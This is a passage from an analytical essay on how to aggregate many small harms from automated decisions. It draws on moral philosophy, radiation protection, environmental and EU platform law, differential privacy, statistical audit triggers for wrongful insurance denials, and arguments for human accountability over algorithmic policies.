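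Alex Voorhoeve's *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) develops a position between refusing to add and adding everything. On this view, we add up only the claims that are strong enough compared with the strongest claim against them. To test whether a smaller claim counts, Voorhoeve asks whether a person could permissibly avoid the smaller loss themselves instead of saving a stranger from the larger one. Many people think someone may refuse to give up the use of their legs to save a stranger's life, so enough cases of paralysis could outweigh a death. Hardly anyone thinks a person may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches don't count against a death, however many there are.

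Suppose a public agency has the staff to pursue only one of two cases. It can stop the retailer's overcharge, which will cost 10 million people ten dollars each, or it can overturn an insurer's wrongful refusal to cover an operation that a patient needs to survive. On Scanlon's approach, the agency should help the patient, because the patient's objection is far stronger than any one customer's. The agency should also help the patient under Voorhoeve's test, because nobody may let a stranger die to keep ten dollars.

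The answer could change if losing ten dollars hurt some customers more than others. If a few hundred of the 10 million customers were so poor that the loss made them go without medicine, their claims might be strong enough to count. The agency would need to know about these customers, and it couldn't learn about them from the average loss.

### Speed limits and small risks

Alastair Norcross's *Comparing Harms* (1997) argues that we already let small benefits outweigh deaths. A lower speed limit on main roads would save lives each year but make journeys slightly longer for millions of drivers. Most people don't think governments must therefore lower the limit.

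Norcross also uses a chain of comparisons. One death may be less bad than some large number of people losing both legs, which may be less bad than a larger number losing one leg, and so on down to headaches. If each step is right and "worse than" carries through the chain, some number of headaches is worse than a death. Voorhoeve accepts many of the steps but not the conclusion. On his view, the right choice between two options can depend on which other options are available, which some philosophers find hard to accept.

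One could reply that speed limits are different because every driver gains a little time and accepts a little risk, while Jones gains nothing from the football. Joe Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) uses risk to argue against views like Voorhoeve's, and concludes that we should always add harms together. In a simplified version of this kind of argument, 10 million people each face a one-in-ten-million chance of death, and each could pay ten dollars to remove it. An official asks them one at a time, and they all prefer to keep the money. Each refusal seems reasonable, but together the refusals save 100 million dollars and result in one death on average. Anyone who thinks that ten-dollar losses can never outweigh a death must either condemn choices that each person reasonably made for themselves, or explain why 10 million acceptable choices are unacceptable together.

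The argument is powerful, but one can reply that it matters whether anyone knows who will die. The official's 10 million people are all in the same position when they choose, while the agency's patient is a known person who already has a diagnosis.

The table applies these positions to four sums.

| May one add these up? | Scanlon | Voorhoeve | Norcross and Horton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 overcharges to the same customer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
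| Two deaths, against one death | Yes, to break the tie | Yes | Yes |
| Many people's paralysis, against one death | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| 10 million losses of ten dollars, against one death | No | No | Yes |

Even if the ten-dollar losses can be added together, saving the patient may still matter more. If people would typically pay ten dollars to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, then preventing 10 million ten-dollar losses is worth as much to them as preventing ten deaths. That would favour helping the customers. But a full total also includes the 100 million dollars that the retailer receives. If its owners and workers benefit from the money as much as its customers would have, the overcharge causes little net loss, and the agency should save the patient.

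Refusing to add small harms together can have strange results too. Suppose the 100 million dollars goes to 1,000 owners, who receive 100,000 dollars each. If the agency only compares individuals, it should apparently leave the overcharge alone, because each owner has far more at stake than any customer. By that reasoning, taking a little from many people to give a lot to a few would nearly always be acceptable. Scanlon can avoid this result because an objection may rest on something other than the size of the loss, such as the retailer having misled its customers. But an agency that relies on such an objection has to show that the overcharge was unfair, and the amount alone doesn't show that.

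### Before and after the refusal

The difference between unknown and known victims matters especially for automated policies, because a company sets the policy before anyone knows whom it will affect. Suppose a stricter check saves each of an insurer's 10 million members ten dollars a year but wrongly refuses one member a year a life-saving operation. When the insurer chooses the check, each member faces a one-in-ten-million risk, which many might accept for ten dollars. But once the patient appeals, the insurer knows who will die without the operation, and the other members' savings are a poor reason to let the refusal stand.

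One can therefore consistently accept the check and still require the insurer to correct the case. This assumes that the risk is spread evenly. If the software always fails on people with a certain rare condition, their risk was always far higher than one in ten million, and they would have had good reason to reject the check from the start.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a similar dispute. A hospital's software reads brain scans more accurately than people do overall, but it misses one patient's operable tumour and the patient dies. The family believes a human would probably have found it. The hospital replies that using the software is the best policy, so one should compare the death only with what could have happened under it. The paper defines harm as an outcome worse than some default, and treats the dispute as a disagreement about which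 default is right.

The hospital has a reasonable argument, since switching back to human readers would mean more missed tumours. The insurer's argument is weaker. If its own rules entitled the patient to the operation, those rules set the default, and good average results don't change what it owed this patient.

### Collective dose

Radiation protection offers a practical precedent for adding up very small effects. In *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (1987), written after the Chernobyl explosion and the toxic leak at Bhopal, Kristin Shrader-Frechette asked whether we may ignore acts that have slight and supposedly imperceptible effects on large numbers of people. Radiation specialists already had a way to calculate the total of such effects.

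A person's radiation dose is measured in sieverts, a unit that reflects the likely damage to health. The *collective dose* is the sum of the doses to everyone exposed. If 10 million people each receive 10 microsieverts, or millionths of a sievert, the collective dose is 100 person-sieverts. Each person has received about as much radiation as natural sources deliver in a day and a half.

For planning purposes, authorities generally assume that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the radiation dose, with no safe level. If the risk of a fatal cancer is about 5% per sievert, a collective dose of 100 person-sieverts implies about five deaths.

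The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow in their rules, warned against this last calculation in its 2007 recommendations. It supports using collective dose to compare options, such as two ways of repairing a reactor, but considers it unreasonable to predict cancer deaths from trivial doses to large populations, because the result hides very large uncertainties. Much of the evidence on risk comes from people who received far higher doses, such as survivors of the atomic bombs. The true number of deaths from 10 microsieverts each might be five, or fewer, or none. Counting cancer deaths would not settle the question either. If about 2 million of the 10 million people will die of cancer anyway, chance alone can easily change that number by more than a thousand.

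The Commission's reason is doubt about the facts, which doesn't imply that it is morally impossible to add small harms together. If the risk is proportional to the dose, five people will die, and each of them loses as much as anyone else who dies of cancer. Scanlon could take their deaths seriously without adding up any trivial losses. Collective dose adds up small chances of a terrible harm, while the retailer's total adds up small harms that certainly happen. Parfit makes a similar distinction about radiation that causes a fatal cancer years later. The victim may never learn the cause, but the harm is perceptible.

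The Commission's warning therefore applies when someone converts a small measured change into a serious outcome without knowing whether the conversion holds at that size. Facebook's experiment, for example, found slightly fewer positive words in people's posts. A researcher could use that to estimate thousands of cases of depression by assuming that the risk rises in proportion to the drop, but it would be safer to report the drop itself. The warning doesn't apply to the retailer's losses, because once people agree on the baseline, 10 million losses of ten dollars add up to 100 million dollars.

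The Commission also recommends breaking down a collective dose by the size of the individual doses and by who received them, when, and where, because a single total can mislead. Breaking down the retailer's total in the same way would show whether a few customers had very large losses.

### Harms that are not sums

Adding up personal losses misses some of a policy's effects on a population. Suppose a platform shows a voting reminder only to supporters of one party, and a thousand more of them vote. Their candidate, who would have lost by 600 votes, wins by 400. The thousand voters have lost nothing, and may well be glad of the reminder. Everyone else votes as they would have anyway, so the total of what each person lost when the platform acted is zero.

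Adding up how people fare under the winner can miss the harm a platform does by distorting an election, because people may gain overall if the winner governs well. Nefsky similarly notes that who wins an election can matter a great deal morally even if neither result would cause more harm than the other. In Smuha's terms, the harm of distorting an election is societal.

The platform's conduct is also objectionable under views that restrict adding small harms together, because every citizen can object that a company secretly gave one side an advantage in choosing the government. This objection is serious even if only one person makes it. The same interference would not be twice as bad in a state with twice as many people.

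Measuring such a harm also takes a different calculation, which compares the votes the reminder added with the winning margin to see whether it changed the result. A thousand votes can decide a close election but not one won by a wide margin, though secretly helping one side may be unfair in either case.

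## Thresholds set for effects on a whole population

Environmental law had to deal with small effects that add up to large ones long before software made decisions. Draining one more field rarely matters much, but Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshes one field at a time. Lawmakers therefore had to decide whether an official judging one project should also consider the effects of the others.

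### Counting other people's projects

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. In 1978, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality issued rules for these studies. The rules defined *cumulative impact* as the effect of an action when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever takes them. Such impacts can result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions" over time (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010).

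Suppose an agency is considering a permit for a well that would take 1% of a river's summer flow. Other wells already take 30%, and the agency expects applications for another 10%. Under the 1978 definition, it would have to consider the effects of losing 41% of the flow. It could still approve the well, because NEPA requires agencies to consider effects but not to avoid them, and the definition set no limit on the total.

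The definition is no longer in force. The Council repealed it in 2020 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021) and restored cumulative effects to its rules in 2022. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) then withdrew all of its NEPA rules, effective 11 April 2025, and a final rule of the same title (2026) confirmed the withdrawal in January. The Council reasoned that it probably lacked the power to bind other agencies after President Trump revoked a 1977 order that had told it to issue the rules, and this reason does not depend on whether small effects add up.

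New guidance does favour a narrower duty, though it isn't binding. According to Harvard EELP's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026), the Council told agencies in September 2025 that NEPA does not require them to analyse the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place. One argument for narrowing the duty is that reviews had become very long, as the Supreme Court complained in May 2025, and a duty to consider everyone else's actions does lack an obvious stopping point.

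### Ireland's bogs

Ireland required an environmental assessment for peat extraction only if a project covered at least 50 hectares. The threshold was 70 hectares for new forests and 100 for land reclamation. In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the European Court of Justice ruled that all three thresholds broke EU law.

A survey of the Burren, a limestone landscape full of archaeological remains, had found 59 new reclamation sites covering 256 hectares, or about four hectares each. None had needed an assessment. No peat project in Ireland had ever had one either. At Clonfinane Bog, a company began extracting peat in 1994 on less than 50 hectares, the limit above which a project needed an assessment. The project had grown past that limit by 1996, when someone first asked whether it needed one.

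Ireland replied that nobody had proved that developers were abusing the thresholds, and that 256 hectares was little in an area of about 30,000. It also argued that the cost of an assessment would stop farmers from cutting turf for their own use. The Court held that the European Commission didn't have to wait for damage, because the wording of the law was itself at fault. A country may use thresholds to sort projects, but it may not exempt nearly all projects of one kind unless those projects together are unlikely to have significant effects. Size alone is also a poor test, since even a small project can ruin a sensitive site.

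The same reasoning would be useful for consequence thresholds. A legislator who exempts every automated decision with an effect below 100 dollars would have to consider the combined effect that all the exempt decisions could have, as with the retailer's 2 billion prices. The people who write the threshold make this check, so it doesn't depend on a company noticing or admitting that its own total is large.

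However, the Court could count only projects as the law defined them. Sheep farming had also expanded rapidly and may have damaged a great deal of land, but the Commission lost on that point because it failed to show that grazing sheep was a "project". Enforcement was also slow, and in 2003 the Commission asked for a fine of €21,600 a day. A minister told the Oireachtas (2005), Ireland's parliament, that new regulations set a threshold of 10 hectares for peat. A lower threshold makes it harder to split a project, but it doesn't by itself require neighbouring sites to be counted together. The European Commission has since referred Ireland to the Court again over its assessments of peat extraction.

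Smuha suggests borrowing three measures from environmental law to deal with societal harm from AI: compulsory impact assessments open to public comment, independent monitoring, and rights to obtain information and to go to court without first proving a personal loss.

### Platforms with 45 million users

The EU's Digital Services Act, which became law in 2022, requires assessments of this general kind from the largest online platforms and search engines. A service qualifies if at least 45 million people in the EU, about 10% of the population, use it each month. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to the list in August 2026.

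At least once a year, these companies must assess the systemic risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public health, children and people's mental well-being. They must consider how their ranking systems contribute to these risks, and repeat the assessment before launching a feature that is likely to affect them critically. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them, such as changing how they rank posts. An independent auditor checks their compliance every year at their expense, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

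This is a form of per-population accounting, but the 45 million figure refers to users, not harm. It determines which companies must look for large effects but does not limit those effects, so a company can identify the same risk year after year. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission says that scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had been seen billions of times in the EU. The Commission also says that Meta had identified the risk, but that it remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual reports. Meta can still contest these findings of 3 December.

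### What the Commission wants from TikTok

The Commission has fined companies under the Act mainly for more clear-cut violations. Chávarri (2026), in *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*, reports that the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million in July 2026 for failing to control the sale of unsafe or illegal products. Cases about ranking are newer and mostly unresolved.

In February 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over addictive design, including its endless scroll. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In July, the Commission objected to similar features of Instagram and Facebook, including their personalised recommendations (MediaPost, *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act*, 2026).

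The European Commission also issued findings against TikTok in July, about protections on minors' accounts. A third set, from 6 November, concerns how TikTok ranks videos. Its main feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* argues that this can harm people when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules because they wanted to challenge the repetition, not the videos. They analysed about 20,000 of them with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists, and said they didn't need the exact algorithm.

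*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users say they want instead of on signals such as how long they watch. TikTok can still challenge the findings, so this is not yet an order. The Commission has also proposed a law that would bar platforms from relying only on such signals when they recommend content to children.

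The case suggests that the Act can apply to videos that are harmless individually. But it concerns the cumulative effect on one person, who may become seriously ill after seeing hundreds of similar videos. It won't resolve whether the Act also applies when a ranking rule has only a slight effect on each person, as X's algorithm may have had on political opinions.

### Lawful systems and their totals

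Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) argues in *Collective Societal Risks* (April 2026) that EU law deals poorly with such effects because it focuses on technical faults, illegal content and harm to identifiable people. A recommendation system can have none of these problems and still change what a whole population reads or buys. The Digital Services Act mentions some population-wide risks, but it sets no enforceable threshold at which their accumulation requires action. No authority has a clear mandate to manage them either, because separate regulators handle products and platform services.

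The AI Act's rules on "systemic risk" don't cover a simple program that sets prices across a country. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Act uses the term only for risks specific to highly capable general-purpose models.

The Swedish analysis is stronger on the law than on the size of the effects. It treats the existence of these effects as settled, citing Facebook's experiments on voting and emotional words. Both experiments found effects, but the voting experiment left the total very uncertain, and the experiment on emotional words didn't measure how people felt. The analysis concedes that researchers still disagree about how much filter bubbles matter. It proposes no new legislation, and says that any new measure should come with evidence that regulators can monitor and verify its effects.

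Li and colleagues (October 2026) want AI companies to provide similar evidence about long-term use. A company that sells an AI companion, for example, should state which patterns of use it tested, on whom and for how long. Researchers should define what would count as harm before the study begins, because a change in someone's beliefs or habits may be an improvement. Li and colleagues would require less for a tool people use once than for a personal adviser. That seems sensible, but they don't say how large a cumulative effect would have to be before anyone must act.

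### A limit on large accidents

Industrial safety offers one way to set a number. Dutch planning rules for hazardous plants long had two standards. The first limited each person's own risk, so that someone living at a given spot near the plant should have no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying in an accident there. The second concerned *group risk*, the chance of an accident that kills many people at once. Accidents that kill N or more people should happen less often than 0.001/N² times a year:

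| People killed | Highest yearly frequency |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in a billion |

Engineers plot these frequencies against N and call the result an F-N curve. A plant meets the standard if its curve stays below the limit at every value of N.

Suppose a plant has a one-in-a-million chance per year of an explosion that would kill everyone in the nearest street. If ten people live there, the plant meets both standards. If a developer then builds flats for 1,000 people in the street, the group risk is now a thousand times the limit. Assessing residents one at a time would miss this, because each person's risk is still one in a million.

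The line is steep because N is squared, so the standard treats one accident with 100 deaths as much worse than ten accidents with ten deaths each. People disagree about whether that is right. Dutch authorities could still approve a plan above the group line, but they had to justify it publicly.

A similar curve could limit bursts of software errors. Suppose a rule allows a day with 10,000 or more errors once a year, and a day with 100,000 or more only once in ten years. A system that makes 5,000 errors every day would pass, while one with the same average that makes 500,000 errors every hundredth day would fail. But a curve for accidents would do little to limit the retailer's five-cent losses, which customers bear at a steady rate without any accident.

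### A budget for small losses

*Differential privacy* deals with a steady loss. It is a way to publish statistics about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about each member, usually by adding random noise to the results. A method M satisfies it at level ε if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set of possible results S:

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S)

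At ε = 0.01, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.01, so someone who sees the result can learn almost nothing about that person. But if the organisation publishes 100 such statistics, the privacy losses can add up to 100 × 0.01 = 1, and the factor rises to about 2.7. If the organisation has set a *privacy budget* of 1, it has used all of it and must stop publishing from those data or accept a weaker guarantee.

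The simple sum is a cautious upper limit. If the organisation accepts a one-in-100,000 allowance for the guarantee to fail, a more advanced formula gives a total of about 0.5 for the same 100 releases. Both methods count every release, however small.

A privacy budget adds up one person's losses over many releases, but not the losses of different people. The mathematics also doesn't determine how large the budget should be. The US Census Bureau chose 19.61, far above 1, for the 2020 figures that states use to draw voting districts because it wanted accurate figures.

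An insurer could set a similar budget for wrongful denials across all its patients, such as 10,000 a year. If it expected a stricter setting to add 500, it would subtract those 500 from the budget before making the change. A privacy expert can prove a limit on how much privacy a data release will lose, but the insurer can only estimate the added denials, so it needs to measure them after the change.

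### Building a trigger for wrongful denials

Suppose the insurer's software handles a million requests for treatment a year and denies 8% of them. Suppose also that one denial in eight is wrongful, close to the 13% that federal reviewers found in Medicare Advantage. That makes 10,000 wrongful denials a year, or 1% of all requests. A regulator wants an alarm if wrongful denials reach 1.5% of requests, which would mean another 5,000 a year.

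The regulator first has to define the effect. A wrongful denial could mean one that broke the insurer's own rules, one that broke Medicare's, or one that left the patient worse off. An auditor can check the first two from the patient's file, but checking the third may take months of follow-up. Medicare's rules are probably the best standard because the insurer can't change them.

The *baseline*, here 1%, should stay fixed. If the regulator compares each year only with the year before, the rate can rise by a fifth every year and double in four years without ever rising by half in a single year. Keeping the baseline fixed doesn't mean that 10,000 wrongful denials are acceptable, and the regulator may also want a lower target.

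A shorter *period* catches problems sooner but produces more false alarms. At a rate of 1.5%, about 1,250 more patients than usual receive a wrongful denial every quarter, so waiting a full year for more data would allow about 5,000 extra denials. But if each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, twelve monthly tests have a 46% chance of at least one in a year.

The regulator should also decide in advance how to break down the figures by group. Suppose patients with a certain condition make 2% of requests, and their rate of wrongful denials rises from 1% to 20%. They suffer 4,000 wrongful denials a year instead of 200, but the overall rate rises only to 1.38%. Radiation authorities break down a collective dose for much the same reason.

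### How many cases to audit

The *sample* has to be large enough to distinguish a real increase from chance. If p₀ is the baseline rate and p₁ the rate worth detecting, the number of cases needed is roughly:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.645 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the increase when it is real. With p₀ = 0.01 and p₁ = 0.015, n is about 2,800. Smaller increases take far more cases:

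| Rate to detect, against 1% | Extra wrongful denials a year | Cases to audit |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10,000 | 800 |
| 1.5% | 5,000 | 2,800 |
| 1.2% | 2,000 | 16,000 |
| 1.1% | 1,000 | 63,000 |

In a random sample of 2,800 cases, auditors should find about 28 wrongful denials at the baseline rate and 42 at the higher one. The *alarm rule* could trigger at 37 or more wrongful denials. Because cases come in whole numbers, the chance of a false alarm is then closer to 6%. The rule will still miss one in five real increases to the higher rate.

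Only a refusal can be a wrongful denial, so the auditors can skip the approvals and read about 224 files. If they mistakenly judge 5% of the proper refusals to be wrongful, they add about ten to the count, which brings an ordinary quarter close to triggering the alarm. Having the same auditors measure the baseline, without knowing which files are old and which are new, would remove most of this problem. It would also require more files, since comparing two samples needs about 6,100 cases in each.

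Checking groups separately requires even more cases, 28,000 for ten groups of 2,800. Ten tests at the 5% significance level also have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Li and colleagues also warn that badly designed comparisons between groups can produce unreliable findings. A regulator could settle for detecting only larger changes in small groups, since about 300 cases are enough to detect a tripling.

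### Catching a slow rise

Separate tests are poor at detecting a slow rise, because each one ignores the results before it. The statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy for factory inspection in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. It keeps a running total of how far each result exceeds a reference value:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the number of wrongful denials that auditors find in month t, and k is the reference value. The total S never falls below zero, so low counts in one year can't offset high counts in a later one. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h.

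Suppose auditors sample 1,000 requests a month. They expect 10 wrongful denials if the rate is 1% and 15 if it is 1.5%. The regulator sets k halfway between these counts, at 12.5, and sets h at 10. A separate test of each month at the 5% level would raise an alarm only at 16 or more wrongful denials.

| Month | Wrongful denials found | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | 0.5 |
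| 3 | 14 | 2 |
| 4 | 15 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 14 | 6 |
| 6 | 15 | 8.5 |
| 7 | 15 | 11 |

No single month reaches 16, but the running total passes 10 in the seventh month. With these settings, a false alarm should occur only about once in 30 or 40 years, and a sudden rise to 1.5% should set off the alarm after about five months on average. A monthly test with similarly few false alarms would need a threshold of 20 wrongful denials in a month, and would take about eight months to detect the same rise.

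The reference value, k, also determines how large a rise in the rate of wrongful denials can go undetected. If the rate settles at 1.2%, auditors will find about 12 a month, just below k, and the alarm may not sound for years. During that time, 2,000 more patients a year will be wrongly denied. A yearly budget would catch this, so it makes sense to use it alongside the rule.

### When everyone is under the same policy

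An auditor can check denials by comparing each file with a written rule, so the audit doesn't need a comparison group of patients unaffected by the software. There is no such rule for political opinions or the price of milk. For those, the regulator has to know what would have happened without the policy, and there may be no unaffected group to compare with.

Keeping a small group of users on the old settings for comparison is reasonable when nobody knows whether the new ones are better, but much harder to defend when a company is testing a safeguard. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from about 10% of its users. A 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 was in that group. This doesn't prove that the changes would have helped. But a company that runs such a comparison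 should at least exclude vulnerable people, set an end date and stop early if the safeguard works.

Without a comparison group, a regulator who compares heavy users with light ones could blame a chatbot for loneliness it didn't cause. Li and colleagues cite a four-week study of chatbots in which the versions researchers randomly assigned made no significant difference to people's well-being. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have used it more because they already felt bad.

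Introducing a policy in some regions first is often the best compromise, and it let Neprash and Barnett measure the effects of Medicare's pilot. If a policy already covers everyone, the regulator could ask the company to switch it off in a few randomly chosen places. However, the experiments on X showed that this measures the effect of removing the policy now and may miss effects it has already had. The regulator could also measure a platform's performative power, but that measures the platform's ability to change people's behavior rather than the change it has caused.

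### Many firms below one limit

The Irish threshold for forests counted everything that one developer planted on adjoining land within three years. Several developers could still cover a whole nature area with trees if each stayed below 70 hectares. The American definition avoided this by counting actions "regardless of what agency (Federal or non-Federal) or person" took them.

For automated systems, a regulator could set a limit for the whole market and divide it among the companies. The clinic that ten insurers are steering patients away from can lose 200 patients and stay open. If each insurer may divert at most 20, the clinic survives, and an insurer that diverts 25 can no longer claim that its contribution makes no difference. An insurer that needs less than its share could transfer the unused part to another insurer.

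This works when each firm's contribution is separate, which was not the case at the German petrol stations. In towns with two stations, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre only when both had adopted pricing software. If the regulator asks what would happen if one station gave up the software, each is responsible for the full 3.2 cents, and the two shares add up to twice the actual increase. If it asks what each would have caused alone, neither is responsible for any of it. The regulator could assign half to each station, but only by convention. It would be simpler to set the trigger on margins in the town and apply any duties to both stations.

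Someone also has to see every firm's figures. Firms shouldn't exchange them directly, since the Justice Department objected to the sharing of competitors' data through RealPage's software. They could instead report their figures to a public authority that publishes only the total.

### Gaming the measure

Once a number has consequences, people will try to improve it. The insurer could lower its audited rate of wrongful denials by asking for more documents until patients give up, since a request that a patient withdraws isn't a denial. It could also leave requests unanswered, or make the request form so long that doctors stop submitting it. The audited rate would fall while fewer patients got treatment.

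The regulator can make this harder by tracking waiting times, withdrawn requests and the number of treatments patients receive. If wrongful denials fall by half but treatments fall too, something other than better decisions probably explains the drop in denials. An outside body should choose the files to audit throughout the year, so that the insurer can't be generous only in the month of the audit.

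Secrecy also helps. Commission officials told journalists they have to keep their methods for testing TikTok secret because platforms would otherwise game them. But a company can't easily contest a test it isn't allowed to see. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the effect being measured, the baseline and the limit, keep secret which cases or test accounts the auditors will use, and show the company the evidence after an alarm.

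A fixed limit also gives an insurer little reason to improve once its error rate is safely below the limit. If errors drop, the insurer could even adopt a stricter cut-off while staying under the limit. Lowering the baseline after a lasting improvement would prevent this, but an insurer that expects a lower baseline may prefer not to improve. Publishing every insurer's rate, even when it is within the limit, would give insurers some reason to do better.

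### Harms that nobody measures

A trigger for wrongful denials won't go off if the software starts approving too many dangerous operations. The regulator could add a trigger for that too, but only after someone has thought of the problem.

Tracking many outcomes at once helps, but it also produces more false alarms. If a regulator tests 100 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it should still expect about five alarms. It can treat each alarm as a lead and check it in new data, where a false alarm has only a 5% chance of appearing again.

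Complaints can reveal a problem that nobody has listed, as doctors' complaints did in Medicare's pilot. Li and colleagues suggest letting people report a sequence of events without identifying one offending sentence. This would help someone who feels worse after months of using a feed or a chatbot but can't point to a single bad recommendation. Few people will report a five-cent loss even this way, so Smuha's threshold problem remains.

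Companies could also keep a random sample of past decisions and the settings in force at the time. If researchers suspected in 2030 that a ranking rule from 2026 had reduced small publishers' sales, they could compare what it showed people with what an earlier rule had shown. The archive would contain sensitive information about people, and Li and colleagues warn that the search for slow harms can itself become a reason for surveillance. A sample of one decision in 10,000 would still include 200,000 of the retailer's 2 billion prices each year, and most of those records would not need a customer's name.

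## Whether a crossed limit should put the whole policy under human authority

Suppose the insurer's alarm goes off. The auditors' sample suggests that the software now wrongly denies treatment to an extra 5,000 patients a year. The insurer can correct the cases in the sample, but the same settings will keep producing wrongful denials. Someone has to decide whether the insurer may keep using those settings, and people disagree about whether the insurer should make that decision itself.

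### A person in the decision, or an institution over the pattern

Engin and colleagues make the most direct case for human authority. They argue that a person must take part in making some decisions, however good the software is, and that reviewing its output afterwards is not enough. These are decisions that affect fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences or require moral judgement that nobody can fully spell out in advance, such as whether to grant bail.

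Engin and colleagues then extend the argument to patterns of decisions. Removing one post rarely affects anyone's fundamental rights, but millions of removals can narrow what a society is able to discuss. A person who watched every removal would still miss this, because no single removal shows the pattern. They therefore call for an institution that continuously monitors the effect on the population and has the power to correct it.

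Their main argument is about accountability. An organisation can make software *answerable* by logging its outputs, inspecting its rules and auditing its results. *Accountability*, in their sense, requires a person or institution that bears responsibility and that others can punish, remove or overrule. In a traditional ministry, a civil servant answers to a minister, the minister to parliament and parliament to the voters, but voters cannot remove software from office. The argument doesn't assume that people make better decisions than software, and they leave that question open.

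Australia's Robodebt scheme, one of the paper's examples, shows how hard it can be to find the responsible person afterwards. From 2016, the government compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with their tax records, often assuming that they had earned their annual income evenly across the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and then lost their job would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they rightly claimed benefits. Officials gradually removed human review of the debt notices. Hundreds of thousands of the debts were unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, to establish who was accountable.

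Engin and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that software's decisions are already human decisions because people write the rules it follows. They reply that bail and similar decisions involve circumstances that the people who wrote the rules didn't foresee, so those people can't have decided them. This reply works well for a bail hearing but less well for the combined effect of many small decisions. The retailer's five cents involves no unforeseen circumstances, since somebody chose it and it had the intended effect on every purchase. A person did make that decision, but there may be nobody outside the company who can hold that person to account.

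Another objection is that a second AI system could supervise the first. Engin and colleagues reply that this only makes the chain of responsibility longer. If the supervising system misses a problem, people still have to ask who is responsible for that system. But they consider software that monitors totals and alerts people necessary, because nobody could follow millions of decisions without it.

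The objection they take most seriously is that well-designed software can be more consistent than a bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept this, but reply that such improvements don't settle who is accountable for the results. Accountability can matter even to a patient who cares more about getting the right treatment than about having someone to blame, because executives who might lose their jobs over wrongful denials have a stronger reason to prevent them.

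The paper gives no number at which a pattern requires correction. It leaves the boundaries in particular fields, and ways of making accumulated effects visible, to later research. It calls for monitoring and correction, which would allow an organisation to introduce a policy without permission and answer for the effects later. Requiring approval beforehand would need a further argument, such as that the harm would be hard to undo.

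Engin and colleagues also limit the proposal for patterns to effects on a society's ability to inform and govern itself. Elsewhere they treat accumulated disadvantage to particular groups as a problem of legitimacy too, but that doesn't describe the retailer's pricing, which charges everyone the same extra five cents. Their argument therefore supports human authority over a platform's ranking rule much more clearly than over the price of milk.

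### Rulings on individuals and rules for everyone

American courts have long treated a ruling on one person differently from a rule for everyone. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), Denver had paved a street and charged neighbouring landowners for it. The city council let the owners file written objections, then confirmed each owner's share without holding a hearing. The US Supreme Court ruled that when a legislature lets a lower body decide who pays a tax and how much, each taxpayer must have a chance to argue their case, however briefly, and to offer evidence if necessary.

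In a later case, *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915), Colorado officials had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%, and one owner complained that it had received no hearing. The US Supreme Court ruled against the owner. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a government couldn't function if everyone had an individual say in every general rule, and that people subject to such a rule are protected instead by "their power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule".

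The insurer's cut-off is a general rule in this sense. A patient can appeal on the ground that the insurer misjudged their case, but not on the ground that the cut-off is too strict for everybody. Patients don't elect the insurer's managers either. The two rulings limit only governments, so they give nobody a right against a private company. But they help explain why a company that offers only appeals is missing a way for people to challenge the rule itself. The retailer's customers do have some power over its prices because they can shop elsewhere, but only if they notice the five cents.

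Government agencies have one procedure for individual cases, with notice and a hearing, and another for general rules, with public participation. Each makes up for the limits of the other. Citron (2008) argued in *Technological Due Process* that software breaks down this division. Lawmakers and officials often leave large gaps in how to carry out a law, and programmers have to fill them, as Harvard's Berkman Klein Center notes in describing Citron's argument.

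Suppose a law gives extra help to people who live alone. A programmer has to decide whether a widow counts as living alone if her son comes home from university every summer. The software then applies that answer to every claimant, as a published regulation would, although the public never had a chance to comment on it. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes such programmers as taking over the authority to define policy.

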